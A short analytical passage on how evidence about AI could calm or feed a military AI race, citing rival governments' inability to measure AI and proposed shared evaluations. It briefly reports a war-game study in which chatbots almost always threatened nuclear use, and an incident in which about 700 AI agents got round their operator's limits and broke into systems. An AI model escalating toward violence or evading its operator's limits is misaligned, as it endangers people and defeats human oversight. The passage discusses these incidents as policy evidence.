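Better evidence could also reduce the fear that drives a race. Rendall and colleagues observe that governments can count planes and missiles but cannot reliably measure AI, so two rivals may each believe they would win a war. Evaluators such as AISI could publish tests that both sides accept. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, which is useful for American leaders to know if true. Tests of how AI behaves in a crisis might influence generals more. Euronews'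 *AI on the battlefield* (2026) reports a King's College London study in which chatbots playing a war game almost always threatened to use nuclear weapons.

Evidence about accidents can also encourage military AI development, because it often shows that AI is powerful as well as dangerous. A general who reads about the Hugging Face break-in could conclude that AI agents are too hard to control, or that 700 of them would make a useful attacking force. Investigators could encourage the first conclusion by publishing a full account of how the agents got round their operator's limits but few details of how they broke in.
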